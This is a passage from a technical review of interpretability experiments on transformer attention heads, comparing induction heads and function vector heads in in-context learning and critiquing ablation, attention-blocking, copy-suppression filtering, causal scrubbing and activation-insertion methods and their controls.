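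The comparison slightly favours function vector heads, however. The induction score measures only where a head attends, whereas the function vector score measures how much a head's output helps the model answer few-shot tasks correctly. The top function vector heads have therefore already been chosen for a causal effect very close to the one being tested. Using different tasks for selection and testing does not remove this advantage. A fairer comparison might rank induction heads by how much their output raises the probability of the copied token.

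### The other measure gives a different answer

With the same exclusions, measuring token-loss difference gives the opposite result. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced token-loss difference more than removing function vector heads did, although the gap narrowed as models grew. In the smallest models, removing either group had little more effect than removing random heads. Yin and Steinhardt consider the choice of measure the main reason their conclusion differs from that of Olsson and colleagues. They also attribute the difference to the correlation between the scores and the small size of the models in earlier work.

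*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) reports the same contrast in three new models and helps to explain it. The first was an ordinary model with 36 layers and three billion parameters. The second started with four layers and grew to 36 by repeatedly duplicating its middle four during training. The third was a looped model with 28 layers, eight of which ran twice. All three were trained on the same 100 billion tokens of text. In each model, removing function vector heads lowered few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more.

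They also removed 9% of the heads and measured the increase in loss at every position in texts of 4,096 tokens. Removing function vector heads raised the loss early in the text, and the increase then stayed roughly level. When they removed induction heads, the increase kept growing with position. A constant increase cancels out of the token-loss difference, so removing function vector heads can raise the loss throughout a web page and still have little effect on that difference.

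Ji-An and colleagues used token-loss difference in the episodic-memory study, so function vectors are a weaker rival explanation of their result than successor matching.

Induction heads played a larger role in the grown and looped models. When Kapl and colleagues removed a large enough share of them, few-shot performance and token-loss difference both fell more than in the ordinary model. For tokens late in the text, induction heads eventually became more important than function vector heads, which did not happen in the ordinary model. Duplication may be part of the reason in the grown model, because ten of its 12 strongest induction heads descend from two heads in the original four layers.

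Several features of the experiment limit this conclusion. Kapl and colleagues trained each model only once, so the differences could partly reflect chance in training. Their random baseline used three groups of heads for few-shot performance and 16 for token loss. In the few-shot test, they replaced the heads' outputs only at the last position of the prompt and while the model generated its answer, which left induction heads' outputs earlier in the prompt intact. The function vector score also uses the last position, so this probably makes function vector heads look more important than induction heads. In the token-loss test, they replaced the outputs at every position, so the two tests differ in the ablation as well as in the outcome measured.

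### How the two kinds of head may be related

In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function vector heads after about 16,000. Yin and Steinhardt followed individual heads through training and found that many of those that became function vector heads started with high induction scores, which fell as their function vector scores rose. They saw no head change in the other direction. They offer two conjectures to explain this pattern.

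The first explanation is that induction heads are an early version of function vector heads. On this account, a model learns the simple mechanism first, and some heads later switch to a more effective one. This fits the order of events in training and the small effect of removing induction heads from large trained models. It does not explain why some function vector heads had low induction scores throughout training.

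The second is that function vector heads combine induction with another mechanism. On this view, a head's induction score falls because it starts attending to other things as well, though it may keep doing induction. Yin and Steinhardt object that removing function vector heads that lack high induction scores still does severe damage, which should not happen if these heads need induction to work.

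The exclusion spared only the top 2% of induction heads, which weakens that objection. A function vector head that scores higher on induction than 92% of the model's heads still counts as a head without high induction. A better test of the conjecture would repeat the ablation with function vector heads from the bottom half of the induction ranking, if there are enough of them.

### What exclusion cannot do

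An exclusion control accounts only for rival properties that someone has measured. Yin and Steinhardt excluded heads with one rival property, but did not match the remaining heads on output size or usefulness to later heads. Their main random baseline was not matched by layer either, even though function vector heads are in deeper layers. In an appendix, they removed random heads from one layer at a time. This can show how much depth matters, but it doesn't reproduce the mix of layers in either group of heads.

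Exclusion also leaves out the heads in which two properties may work together. If attending to the right earlier example and summarising the task are useful only in combination, the heads that do both are the ones that matter, and each ablation with exclusion leaves many of them intact. If neither ablation harms in-context learning, that could mean that both properties are necessary, or that either is enough because the remaining heads make up for the ablated ones.

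Compensation can also affect a one-sided result. When Yin and Steinhardt remove induction heads, they keep the top function vector heads, which have fairly high induction scores themselves and may take over some of the copying. The lack of extra damage therefore shows that the model can do without the removed heads as long as it keeps the top function vector heads. It does not show that few-shot learning needs no induction.

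If two properties nearly always occur together, excluding heads with one property can leave too few heads to test the other. This is likely with CMR-like heads, because most heads with high induction scores also have low CMR distances. If a researcher excludes the strong induction heads, the remaining CMR-like heads may be duplicate-token heads or heads that CMR fits only loosely, and ablating them would reveal little about contiguity in the excluded heads.

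Exclusion compares one set of heads with another. Even with perfect scores and plenty of heads, it can show that one kind of head matters more for in-context learning than another, but not which of that head's behaviours is responsible.

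## Blocking the behaviour while keeping the head

Unlike ablating the head, pattern blocking estimates how well the model would do if the head lost only the behaviour under study, the value written earlier as Y(0,1). The researcher blocks the head's attention to the positions that the behaviour targets and leaves the rest of the head working. Many papers call this attention knockout.

Observing where a head attends is no substitute for blocking the behaviour. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews earlier studies that drastically changed attention patterns without changing the model's predictions.

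### How a block works

Suppose a prompt contains the lines "strawberry cat:Foo", "nightstand nurse:Bar" and "grape rabbit:Foo", and ends with "cabinet scientist:". The model should answer "Bar". To block induction at the final colon, a researcher takes four steps:

1. Choose the positions. Induction at a colon means attending to whatever followed earlier colons, which here are the three labels.
2. Set the head's attention scores for those positions to minus infinity before the softmax. Since e raised to minus infinity is 0, their weights become 0.
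3. Let the softmax share the weight among the remaining positions.
4. Run the rest of the model, and compare the result with the intact model and with the model after full ablation of the head.

If the blocked positions had a total weight of m, every other weight grows by the same factor:

A′(i, j) = A(i, j) / (1 − m)

| Weight on the blocked positions before the block | Growth of every other weight |
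|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 98% | 50 times |

The side effect is therefore largest in the heads that show the behaviour most strongly. If a head gave the labels 98% of its weight and "nurse" 1%, blocking its attention to the labels would raise the weight on "nurse" to 50%. *Back to the Question* (2026) blocks attention in models that answer questions about several images. It describes all other attention connections as unchanged, which is true of their scores but not of their weights.

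How much this matters depends on where the remaining weight lies. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studied prompts with invented labels in three models of three to four billion parameters. When no label had appeared twice, the heads that normally read the labels attended to the start of the prompt instead and favoured no label. In such a head, blocking attention to the labels probably moves most of the weight to the first token, which nearly switches the head off. A head that puts less weight on the first token will write more of whatever else it was attending to.

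A researcher can avoid the growth by leaving the attention pattern unchanged and setting the head's value vectors at the chosen positions to zero. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduced this method as value zeroing. For the same inputs, a blocked head's output is the value-zeroed head's output multiplied by 1/(1 − m).

Blocking and value zeroing can give different estimates of how much a token matters. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) applied both to the start-of-text token in a model that controls a robot. From all 15 starting states, blocking changed the final action less than value zeroing did, even though on average it changed the attention layer's output more. A small final effect therefore doesn't guarantee that the edit was small.

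### Crosbie and Shutova's experiment

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) used pattern blocking to test whether induction heads help few-shot learning because they do induction. They studied two open models, Llama-3-8B (1,024 heads) and InternLM2-20B (2,304 heads).

They scored every head on 50 random tokens repeated four times and selected the top 1% (about 10 heads in Llama and 23 in InternLM) and the top 3% (about 31 and 69). The best heads in Llama scored up to 0.98, but only about 3% of its heads reached 0.3, so the top 3% includes some heads that attend mostly elsewhere. For the full ablation, they replaced each head's output with its average over 500 long texts. As a control, they did the same to three random draws of heads from the same layers.

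The main tasks ask the model to label short sequences. In Repetition, "X H X H" is labelled Foo and four random letters are labelled Bar. Recursion uses sequences like "V D D D", and Centre-embedding uses sequences like "X B V B X". In WordSeq 1, a fruit followed by an animal is Foo, while a piece of furniture followed by a profession is Bar. WordSeq 2 pairs vegetables with vehicles and body parts with instruments. Both word tasks also have a version with four labels. In the two-label versions, no example shares a word with the query, so "mango monkey" cannot appear before "mango shark". Without examples, both models score close to chance, which is 50% with two labels.

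The block stops each token from attending to the tokens that followed earlier tokens of the same category. For example, a fruit cannot attend to the animals that came after earlier fruits, and a colon cannot attend to the labels that came after earlier colons. In the letter tasks, the block covers only labels, newlines and colons. The paper's formula swaps its two indices. As written, it blocks attention to later tokens, which these models never allow, so it would have no effect. The block had large effects, so the code must have done something else.

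The table gives results with ten examples, with falls in percentage points.

| Model and task | Heads | Intact accuracy | Fall after ablation | Fall after blocking | Fall after ablating random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Repetition | 1% | 91.3% | 31.6 | 26.0 | 5.4 |
| Llama, Repetition | 3% | 91.3% | 39.8 | 32.6 | 11.6 |
| Llama, WordSeq 1 | 1% | 99.4% | 3.2 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| Llama, WordSeq 1 | 3% | 99.4% | 30.0 | 17.2 | 1.1 |
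| InternLM, Repetition | 1% | 88.1% | 14.7 | 16.0 | 1.2 |
| InternLM, Repetition | 3% | 88.1% | 15.6 | 26.9 | 4.0 |

In the first row, the examples raise Llama's accuracy about 41 points above guessing. Ablating ten induction heads removes 31.6 of those points, blocking their pattern removes 26.0, and ablating ten random heads removes 5.4.

Crosbie and Shutova also ablated the heads on seven ordinary language tasks. They measured the benefit of examples as accuracy with ten examples minus accuracy with none. On a task that asks whether a sentence expresses an opinion, Llama scored 52.6% without examples and 74.7% with ten, a benefit of 22.1 points. Ablating the top 1% of induction heads changed the scores to 52.7% and 60.7%, which cut the benefit by 64%, to 8.0 points. Ablating random heads cut it by 12%. Accuracy without examples barely changed when the induction heads were ablated, which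 suggests that the ablation damaged learning from examples and not the model's general ability to do the task.

The reported 113% loss of benefit on film reviews amounts to about 2.5 points of accuracy, because examples had raised Llama's accuracy by only 2.2 points. Ablating the same heads had a much larger effect when Foo and Bar replaced "Positive" and "Negative" as labels. Accuracy then fell from 94.0% to 70.7%, compared with 93.0% after ablating random heads. On hate speech with ordinary labels, ablating the top 1% of induction heads slightly increased Llama's benefit from examples.

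They did not block the pattern on any of the language tasks, which they list as a limitation. All the evidence about behaviour, as opposed to whole heads, comes from the letter and word sequences.

### What the block adds to the ablation

A blocked head can still attend to any other position, and its output-value part still works. Yet blocking lowered accuracy in both models on every sequence task, often by about as much as full ablation did. If these heads helped for reasons unconnected with the blocked positions, accuracy should have fallen only slightly. Crosbie and Shutova conclude that the heads rely mainly on the blocked pattern.

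They also checked where some of the heads attend during the tasks, so their evidence is not limited to random tokens. Head 30 in layer 15 of Llama, the highest-scoring one, attended from the final colon mostly to the labels, especially the correct one. It also attended from a fruit to words that had followed earlier fruits. Not every head behaved this way, and attention to the labels was clearest in later layers. But for at least some of the heads, the block removed something they do on these prompts.

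Blocking the behaviour is a better test than ablating the whole head. Results like those for Repetition make it hard to argue that the heads contribute only through their other properties, unless the drop in performance was a side effect of the block.

### Why the two falls do not give a share

Dividing the fall from blocking induction by the fall from ablating the heads does not reliably give induction's share of what the heads contribute, because the result can exceed 100%. For InternLM on Repetition with 3% of heads, it is 172%. For Llama on Repetition with the top 1% of heads, it is 82% (26.0 divided by 31.6), and for WordSeq 1 with 3% of heads, it is 57%.

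InternLM did worse after blocking than after ablation in all 24 comparisons. Crosbie and Shutova take this as a sign that its induction heads depend on their usual pattern. But Repetition accuracy was 72.5% when the top 3% of heads were replaced by their averages and 61.2% when the same heads were blocked. The blocked heads' remaining output therefore lowered accuracy by 11.3 points compared with their average output. Redistributed attention could easily cause this, since a head that can't attend to its usual target writes more irrelevant content. Value zeroing would help test that explanation, because it removes the same content without increasing the contribution of the rest.

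The ratio also depends on how the heads are ablated. In an appendix, Crosbie and Shutova repeat the ablations with zeros in place of averages. On WordSeq 1 with 3% of heads ablated, Llama then loses 20.2 points instead of 30.0. The blocking result is unchanged, but its supposed share of the ablation loss rises from 57% to 85%.

The ratio is even less informative when accuracy is near the level of guessing. With 3% of heads targeted, Llama's accuracy on Centre-embedding was 50.7% after ablation and 52.3% after blocking. The two falls in accuracy are almost equal because neither could have been much larger. A paper should report the accuracies and also log-probabilities, which avoid this floor.

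### Blocking the labels blocks every mechanism that reads them

A head that matched only the final colon would attend equally to every label, because every label followed a colon. With five Foo examples and five Bar examples, that would favour neither answer. To choose correctly, the model has to connect the new sequence with the examples of the same kind.

Gao and Gao describe how this can work when the examples are sentences. About twenty heads in the middle layers write the class of each example sentence, such as "complaint", into the position of the label that follows it. About ninety heads in the upper layers then compare these classes with the class of the new sentence and copy the labels that match. Gao and Gao in effect describe the upper heads as induction heads that match by class. This fits the "fuzzy" matching that Crosbie and Shutova propose, but it is a different computation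 from finding an earlier copy of the current token.

Blocking the labels would disable such a head, but it would also disable a head that tallies labels or one that builds a summary of the task from them. The results therefore support the claim that the selected heads help by reading labels and similar positions. They give much weaker support to the claim that prefix matching determines which label the model picks. This limitation matters most in the letter tasks, where the block does not treat the letters of the pattern as a category.

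The direct route from labels to answer may also matter less than one would expect. *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (2024) cut the connections from the example labels to the last token before the answer in every layer. Accuracy fell by 10.2 points, whereas a fall to guessing would have been about 36 points. Information from the labels may have reached the last token through other tokens in the query. Because Crosbie and Shutova's block applies at every token, it closes such indirect routes within the chosen heads, but it does not show where in the prompt the damage occurs.

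### Controls for a block

Crosbie and Shutova compare blocking with ablating the same heads and with ablating random heads. Neither ablation shows how much harm a block does by itself. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), which tests ten kinds of connection between parts of a prompt, explains that the comparison should block other kinds of connection in the same layers, because a block changes the model's computation and not its input.

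| Control | What a large fall would suggest |
|---|---|
| Same heads, other positions with equal weight | Any block of this size harms these heads |
| Random heads from the same layers, same positions | Most heads need to see these positions |
| Same heads and positions, with value zeroing | The missing content matters, apart from any redistribution |
| Same heads, with the labels' total weight spread evenly over them | Favouring the right labels matters |
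| Same heads, blocking labels only and then words only | The positions blocked in that run are the ones that matter |

Blocking the same number of connections is a poor way to match the first control. *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* cut as many random connections as it had cut from the labels, and accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points. But most connections in a transformer carry very little attention, so cutting random ones removes much less attention weight than cutting those from the labels. A fairer control blocks other positions to which the head gives the same total weight.

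If a head gives the labels 60% of its weight, the researcher cannot remove an equal weight from the other positions, which hold only 40%. The researcher can instead remove 30 percentage points from the labels in one run and 30 from the other positions in another. Tokens other than the first can also get a large weight but supply a small vector. *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (2023) cites evidence that frequent, uninformative words do this. Newlines and colons may well do it too, so it is better to match the size of the removed vectors as well as the weight.

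*Seen but Unsaid*, the study of questions about pairs of images, has more complete controls. In its main task, the model identifies which of four shapes in the second image matches a marked shape in the first. Blocking the selected heads' attention from the second image to the first lowered accuracy by 15.2 points in Qwen3-VL-8B (32 heads) and 24.2 points in InternVL3.5-8B (16 heads). Qwen's accuracy was 41% when intact, so it fell almost to the 25% expected from guessing. Both models' drops were larger than at least 95% of those from 20 layer-matched random groups of heads. Blocking the selected heads' attention within the second image lowered accuracy much less.

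The study then kept each head's total attention to the first image fixed and either evened out or shuffled the weights within that image. Accuracy still fell by 15 to 32 points on this task and on another that involves matching points between two views of the same scene. The same edits to random heads, or to heads matched on attention, lowered accuracy by at most 7 points. Because the edits moved no weight to other parts of the prompt, extra attention to unrelated tokens cannot explain the result. The study also reported results separately for items where the size of the residual stream stayed within its normal range, in case the edit had pushed the model into an unusual state.

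The same edit would suit the Foo and Bar prompts. Suppose a head gives 30% and 20% of its attention to two Foo labels and 5% to each of two Bar labels. Evening these out gives each label 15%, so the head still reads the labels but no longer favours Foo. Exact matching on the colon would produce the same even pattern, so if the edit reduced accuracy to 50%, such matching could not be how these heads help to pick the answer.

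One random group is not enough for these controls either. *Inherited Heads* (2026) redirected attention in audio models that keep track of speakers. Five random groups of 29 heads, matched by layer, gave success rates from 0.8% to 65% in the same model.

### Editing the shape of a pattern

A block is too crude for a claim such as temporal contiguity, which concerns the weights around a peak. A finer edit multiplies each weight by a chosen factor g and then rescales the weights so that they sum to one again:

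A′(i, j) = g(i, j) A(i, j) / Σ g(i, k) A(i, k), summed over all k ≤ i

*Mask2Cause* (2026) points out that multiplying the attention weights by g and rescaling them to sum to one is the same as adding the logarithm of g to the scores before the softmax. A factor of 0 blocks a position, and a factor of 1 everywhere changes nothing. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) uses a simpler version that multiplies one weight of one head without rescaling, so the other weights do not change but the total is no longer one. It also reports that an earlier paper did not make clear whether it had multiplied one weight or all of a head's weights, so a researcher should list which positions an edit covers.

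Suppose a head puts 50% of its attention weight on the token after an earlier match (lag +1), 30% on that token's neighbours and 20% on the first token of the text. The table shows four ways of editing the weight on the neighbours.

| Edit | Lag −1 | Lag +1 | Lag +2 | Lag +3 | First token | Distant tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 50% | 15% | 9% | 20% | 0% |
| Block the neighbours | 0% | 71% | 0% | 0% | 29% | 0% |
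| Move their weight to the first token | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Level their weights | 10% | 50% | 10% | 10% | 20% | 0% |
| Move their weight to random distant tokens | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 30% |

The plain block strengthens the peak, with the drawback described earlier. To move the neighbours' weight to the first token instead, the researcher multiplies the neighbours' weights by 0 and the first token's weight by 2.5, the latter by adding 0.92 to the first token's score.

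Levelling the weights removes the slope and the forward asymmetry but keeps the neighbours' total at 30%. If performance falls when the researcher moves the weight to the first token but not when they level it, the neighbours' content helps and the human-like shape of the curve doesn't matter. Moving the weight to distant tokens shows how much irrelevant content harms performance. If performance falls with that edit but not when the weight moves to the first token, the model wasn't using the neighbours, and noise from the distant tokens caused the drop.

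The researcher has to recalculate the factors at every position, because the intact pattern changes with the text. Adding a fixed amount to the scores is easier, but it changes attention more in some heads than in others. Adding 2 to one token's score raises its weight from 5% to 28%, from 50% to 88%, or from 95% to 99%, depending on its starting weight. In *Inherited Heads*, a fixed shift at one strength displaced at least a tenth of the attention that the selected heads gave to their main targets in 75.8% of cases, compared with 54.7% for random heads. The selected heads had more target tokens, an average of 9.5 compared with 5.2, which may be why the same shift moved more of their attention. The comparison is fairer if the researcher sets a target weight and then repeats the edit at a quarter and a half of its full size.

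An invented pattern may also be one that the head never produces. Gao and Gao avoid this by taking keys from a second prompt. To make that prompt, they replaced one example's sentence with a sentence of the opposite class and kept its label, which moved the model 2.87 nats away from the right answer. They then put only the second prompt's keys at the label positions in layers 21 to 29 into the original prompt's run. This changes how strongly later tokens attend to each label but not what the label supplies, and it reproduced 2.35 of the 2.87 nats. Swapping in a different sentence of the same class moved the answer by only 0.08 nats. The edit covered every head in those layers. Replacing the keys of only the eight most selective heads reproduced 0.55 nats, so a test on a few heads could have missed most of the effect.

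*Seen but Unsaid* took the selected heads' attention patterns from a fine-tuned copy of the model and inserted only those patterns into the original model. This recovered between 21% and 51% of the accuracy that fine-tuning had added. General disruption from an edit can explain a loss of accuracy far more easily than a gain like this.

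## Keeping the behaviour while removing the rest of the head

A behaviour-preserving ablation is the reverse of pattern blocking. The researcher deletes everything the head does except the behaviour under study, then measures how much of the head's effect remains. This estimates Y(1,0), which shows how close the behaviour is to being sufficient.

Keeping only the behaviour requires a more exact hypothesis than blocking it. A researcher can block attention to the labels in a prompt knowing only where the labels are. To keep only the behaviour, they have to specify what the head should attend to, what it should write, and what should replace everything else.

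### A head that suppresses repetition

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, kept one behaviour of head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small (L10H7) and removed the rest. They claim that the head mainly lowers the probability of tokens that the model is about to repeat. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because it has already appeared. L10H7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. In narrower tasks, the head lowers the logit of the right answer, such as the right name in sentences about Mary and John or the next token in a repeated random list. McDougall and colleagues treat these as cases of a single behaviour that lowers the model's loss on ordinary text.

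They tested the two parts of the head separately, using its weights:

- **Output-value part.** If the head attends to a single token, which logits does it lower most? For 84.70% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, the token itself is among the ten most suppressed, out of about 50,000.
- **Query-key part.** If the query represents a prediction of one token, which key gets the highest score? For 95.72% of the vocabulary, it is the key of the predicted token.

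These shares count every token in the vocabulary equally, whether rare or common, so they are not shares of the head's effect. Many of the tokens the head fails to suppress are words such as "of", "the" and "in", which make up a large part of any text. Both tests also use idealised inputs. When McDougall and colleagues put idealised keys into real runs, the head's attention to the tokens that mattered fell by a median of 9 percentage points, from an average of 21%.

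### How much of the head's effect the behaviour preserves

To measure the behaviour's share on real text, they built a filter that removes the rest of the head. It works in four steps:

1. Take what the head draws from each earlier token in the intact model.
2. Rank the earlier tokens by how strongly the model already predicts each of them as the next token. Keep the contributions of the top 5% and replace the others with averages.
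3. Within each remaining contribution, keep only the part that directly lowers the logit of the token attended to.
4. Compare the model's predictions with those of the intact model.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they move apart:

KL divergence = Σ p(t) ln(p(t) / q(t)), summed over all tokens t

Here p is the intact model's prediction and q is the altered one. The score compares the filter with removing the head's direct effect on the logits altogether:

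effect preserved = 1 − (average KL divergence with the filter) / (average KL divergence without the head's direct effect)

Suppose only "love" and "war" are possible, and the intact model gives them 20% and 80%. Removing the head changes this to 40% and 60%, a divergence of 0.092 from the intact model. The filter gives 25% and 75%, a divergence of 0.007, so it preserves 1 − 0.007/0.092, or about 92%, of the effect.

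On web text, the full filter preserved 76.9% of L10H7's effect. Restricting only which positions the head reads from preserved 95.2%, and restricting only what it writes preserved 81.1%. In the 1% of positions where removing the head changed the predictions most, the full filter preserved 88.1%. These figures cover only the head's direct effect, which accounts for most of its influence on the loss, and exclude its effects through later heads.

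Knowing the behaviour also helps explain how the model compensates for removed heads. In the task about Mary and John, removing the three main heads that copy the right name leaves L10H7 and a similar head in the last layer with less to suppress. These two heads then lower the name's score less, which makes up for part of the loss. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation in this task to them.

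### What the average hides

The 76.9% is a reduction in KL divergence, which overstates how much of the head's effect on the predictions the filter reproduces. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in the logits. With 23.1% of the divergence remaining, the errors are therefore about half as large as those from removing the head (√0.231 ≈ 0.48). In the example above, the filter restored 15 of the 20 percentage points that "love" had gained, or 75%, but scored 92%.

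Averaging can also let errors cancel out. Suppose the head affects the loss at two positions:

| | Change in loss without the head | Change in loss with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Position 2 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Average | +0.1 | 0 |
| Average size, ignoring the sign | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The filter preserves 100% of the head's effect when measured by the average change in loss, but 50% when measured by the size of the changes. For L10H7, the two figures were 82% and 45%. Increases and decreases in loss could largely cancel out in the average, because removing the head improved the prediction at almost as many positions as it made worse. McDougall and colleagues think the lower figure mostly reflects positions where the head is of little use. At the positions with the most extreme changes in loss, the filter preserved 73.3% of the effect, measured by the size of the changes.

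An average over web text is also a poor measure of a head's effect on rare kinds of text, such as few-shot prompts. A behaviour could account for most of the head's average effect on web text but none of its effect on learning from examples. To support a claim about in-context learning, researchers would need to apply the same filter and measure few-shot accuracy or token-loss difference.

L10H7 scored highest, but filtering preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads in the last three layers, so 0% is not the right baseline either. Researchers should therefore run the filter on heads that are not supposed to show the behaviour.

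The filter also keeps the head's real attention weights for the tokens it lets through. *Measuring the Reliability of Causal Probing Methods* proposes judging an intervention by its completeness (how thoroughly it changes its target) and its selectivity (how little it changes anything else). Here the target is everything except the behaviour, and the removal is incomplete because the real weights may depend on information that the hypothesis leaves out. In a stricter test, McDougall and colleagues recalculated the weights using only how strongly the model predicted each earlier token. With no restriction on the head's output, this preserved just 25% of the effect. The figure rose to 61% when they included related words, such as plurals and capitalised forms, and fitted two extra numbers for every token in the vocabulary.

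The gap between 95.2% and 25% shows that the hypothesis identifies the relevant positions much better than it predicts how much the head attends to them. McDougall and colleagues suspect that the stricter test misses cases of copy suppression and that the head has no other function. The stricter test failed badly in 57 of 6,000 cases, and in 39 of those the head attended most to a capitalised word. That fits their view but doesn't fully explain why the head attends where it does.

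### Causal scrubbing

The filter for L10H7 was made for one head. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a general procedure for testing hypotheses about a model. If a hypothesis implies that some inputs to a component are interchangeable, the researcher swaps them and measures how much of the model's performance remains.

Suppose the hypothesis is that a component registers only whether a number is at least 3. If the number in the current input is 5, the researcher can replace it, for that component only, with 6 or 9 from another input, but not with 1. If the hypothesis is right, this swap does not affect the component, so a fall in performance means that the component was using more information than whether the number is at least 3. The full procedure simultaneously makes all the swaps that the hypothesis allows.

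In 2022, *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applied this to a two-layer model with eight heads per layer and no perceptrons. Two heads in the second layer looked like induction heads. The tests used web text, but only positions after tokens for which induction tends to improve on ordinary word-pair statistics. The intact model's loss there was 0.160. When the two heads received a different, randomly chosen text, the loss rose to 0.213. The score is the share of this increase that a hypothesis avoids:

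loss recovered = (0.213 − loss after the swaps) / 0.053

The simple hypothesis is the two-head account of induction, in which the query comes from the current token, the key from the previous-token head, and the value from the attended token. All other inputs to the heads come from the other text. This recovered 35%, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194.

The post then refined the hypothesis in stages. The table gives the loss recovered when the swaps affect only the queries, only the keys, only the values, or all three.

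| What the induction heads use | Query | Key | Value | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The simple hypothesis | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also the average effect of every first-layer head on nearby tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also the last three tokens, for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also the real attention of four first-layer heads | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Last three tokens, with three of those heads simplified in the queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
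| The same, with two kinds of attention for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

In every row, the last figure is within two percentage points of the product of the other three. For the simple hypothesis, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 is 0.36. The two halves of the L10H7 filter follow the same pattern, since 0.952 × 0.811 is 0.77. Testing the parts of an explanation separately therefore overstates how much the whole explanation recovers. If this pattern held, an explanation with ten independent parts, each recovering 95%, would recover only about 60%.

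The refinements also add effects that the simple account leaves out. The heads respond to matches longer than one token, as when "D" and "urs" both match an earlier "Dursley". Three first-layer heads attend to copies of the current token, which changes the input to the induction heads. A query that reflects the last three tokens partly resembles CMR's temporal context, which also combines recent items. But the experiment tested what determines the heads' attention, and did not test whether attention to the successor's neighbours helps.

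The highest-scoring hypothesis is not the most informative. It recovers 91% because it lets four first-layer heads keep their real attention patterns without specifying what those patterns are. A hypothesis that every input matters would allow no swaps and recover 100%, but it would explain nothing. The post therefore went on to hypotheses that recover slightly less but are more specific. For example, the last one describes when the previous-token head departs from its usual pattern, such as around quotation marks and after "a" or "an".

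As with pattern blocking, the percentages depend on how the heads are ablated. If zero ablation had raised the loss to 0.240, the simple hypothesis would recover about 57% instead of 35%. The percentages also depend on the choice of text, since the post reports lower scores when it includes all tokens. Because each hypothesis was developed in response to earlier scores, the final one should be tested on texts that weren't used to refine it.

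### Inserting a head's output into another run

Insertion also tests sufficiency. The researcher adds a head's output to a run that lacks the necessary information and checks whether the behaviour appears, rather than removing everything around the behaviour.

Todd and colleagues built function vectors in this way. For GPT-J, they took the ten heads with the highest function vector scores, out of 448, and added up their average outputs:

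function vector for a task = Σ average output of head h on prompts for that task, summed over the selected heads

They then added the vector to the residual stream at the last position of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the model. The new prompts had either examples with shuffled answers or no examples. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, counting only questions that the model answers correctly after ten examples with unshuffled answers.

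| Model | Shuffled answers | With the vector | No examples | With the vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

Averaging over prompts with different questions removes the answer to any particular question, so the vector can't work by supplying that answer. The vector also works outside the question-and-answer format. With the antonym vector, 55.2% of GPT-J's continuations of phrases such as 'The word "x", means' contained the opposite of x, up from 1.5% without it.

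Todd and colleagues found that function vectors often encode the range of possible answers, so a vector for naming capitals might raise the logits of all capital cities. But this information alone was not enough to reconstruct a working vector. The gap between 90.8% and 57.5% for GPT-J suggests that the vector is sufficient only with some information from the prompt, such as the format and the kind of answer expected, which even shuffled examples show.

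Yin and Steinhardt repeated the test with shuffled answers in their 12 models, using the top 2% of heads by function vector score, 40 tasks and 1,000 new examples per task. As a control, they inserted the outputs of random heads. Inserting any vector changes the model's state, but one from random heads would not be expected to favour the right task. In most models, the function vector restored most of the accuracy achieved with correct examples.

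The exception was Pythia-2.8B. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that its heads may be too small, with 80 dimensions instead of the 128 in some models of similar size. But GPT-2 XL, with 1.6 billion parameters, was not an exception, even though its heads have only 64 dimensions. Removing function vector heads also harms few-shot accuracy in Pythia-2.8B, so their outputs seem to be important but not sufficient. This would be expected if both the behaviour and the heads' other properties were needed.

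### What an output can do and what it normally does

If inserting an output produces the right behaviour, the rest of the model can use that output, but it may not rely on it when answering an ordinary few-shot prompt. Suppose a model can produce antonyms either by reading a task summary or by comparing the new word with similar examples, and it normally compares examples. Inserting a summary into a prompt without examples could still produce antonyms, because the model can read the summary instead. But removing the heads that write the summary wouldn't reduce its accuracy on ordinary prompts.

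Inserting a function vector also differs from what the heads normally do. In an ordinary run, each head writes in its own layer, and its output varies with the prompt. The insertion adds the heads' average outputs from several layers at a single layer, on top of whatever the heads are already writing. The inserted signal can therefore be stronger, earlier or less noisy than the normal one.

A more direct test of how the model normally uses the function vector heads is to replace their outputs instead of adding to them. In a prompt with antonym examples, the researcher could replace these outputs with the heads' averages from translation prompts. If the model began to translate, the heads' outputs could override every other source of information about the task. If it still gave antonyms, it would have another source at least as strong. Smaller replacements, matched to the usual size of the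 heads' outputs, would show how large a change is needed to switch the task.

*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extends function vectors beyond worked examples to arbitrary task prompts. If a vector taken from a prompt without examples made a model perform a task, that alone would not show how the model learns the task from examples.

### Several explanations can pass the same test

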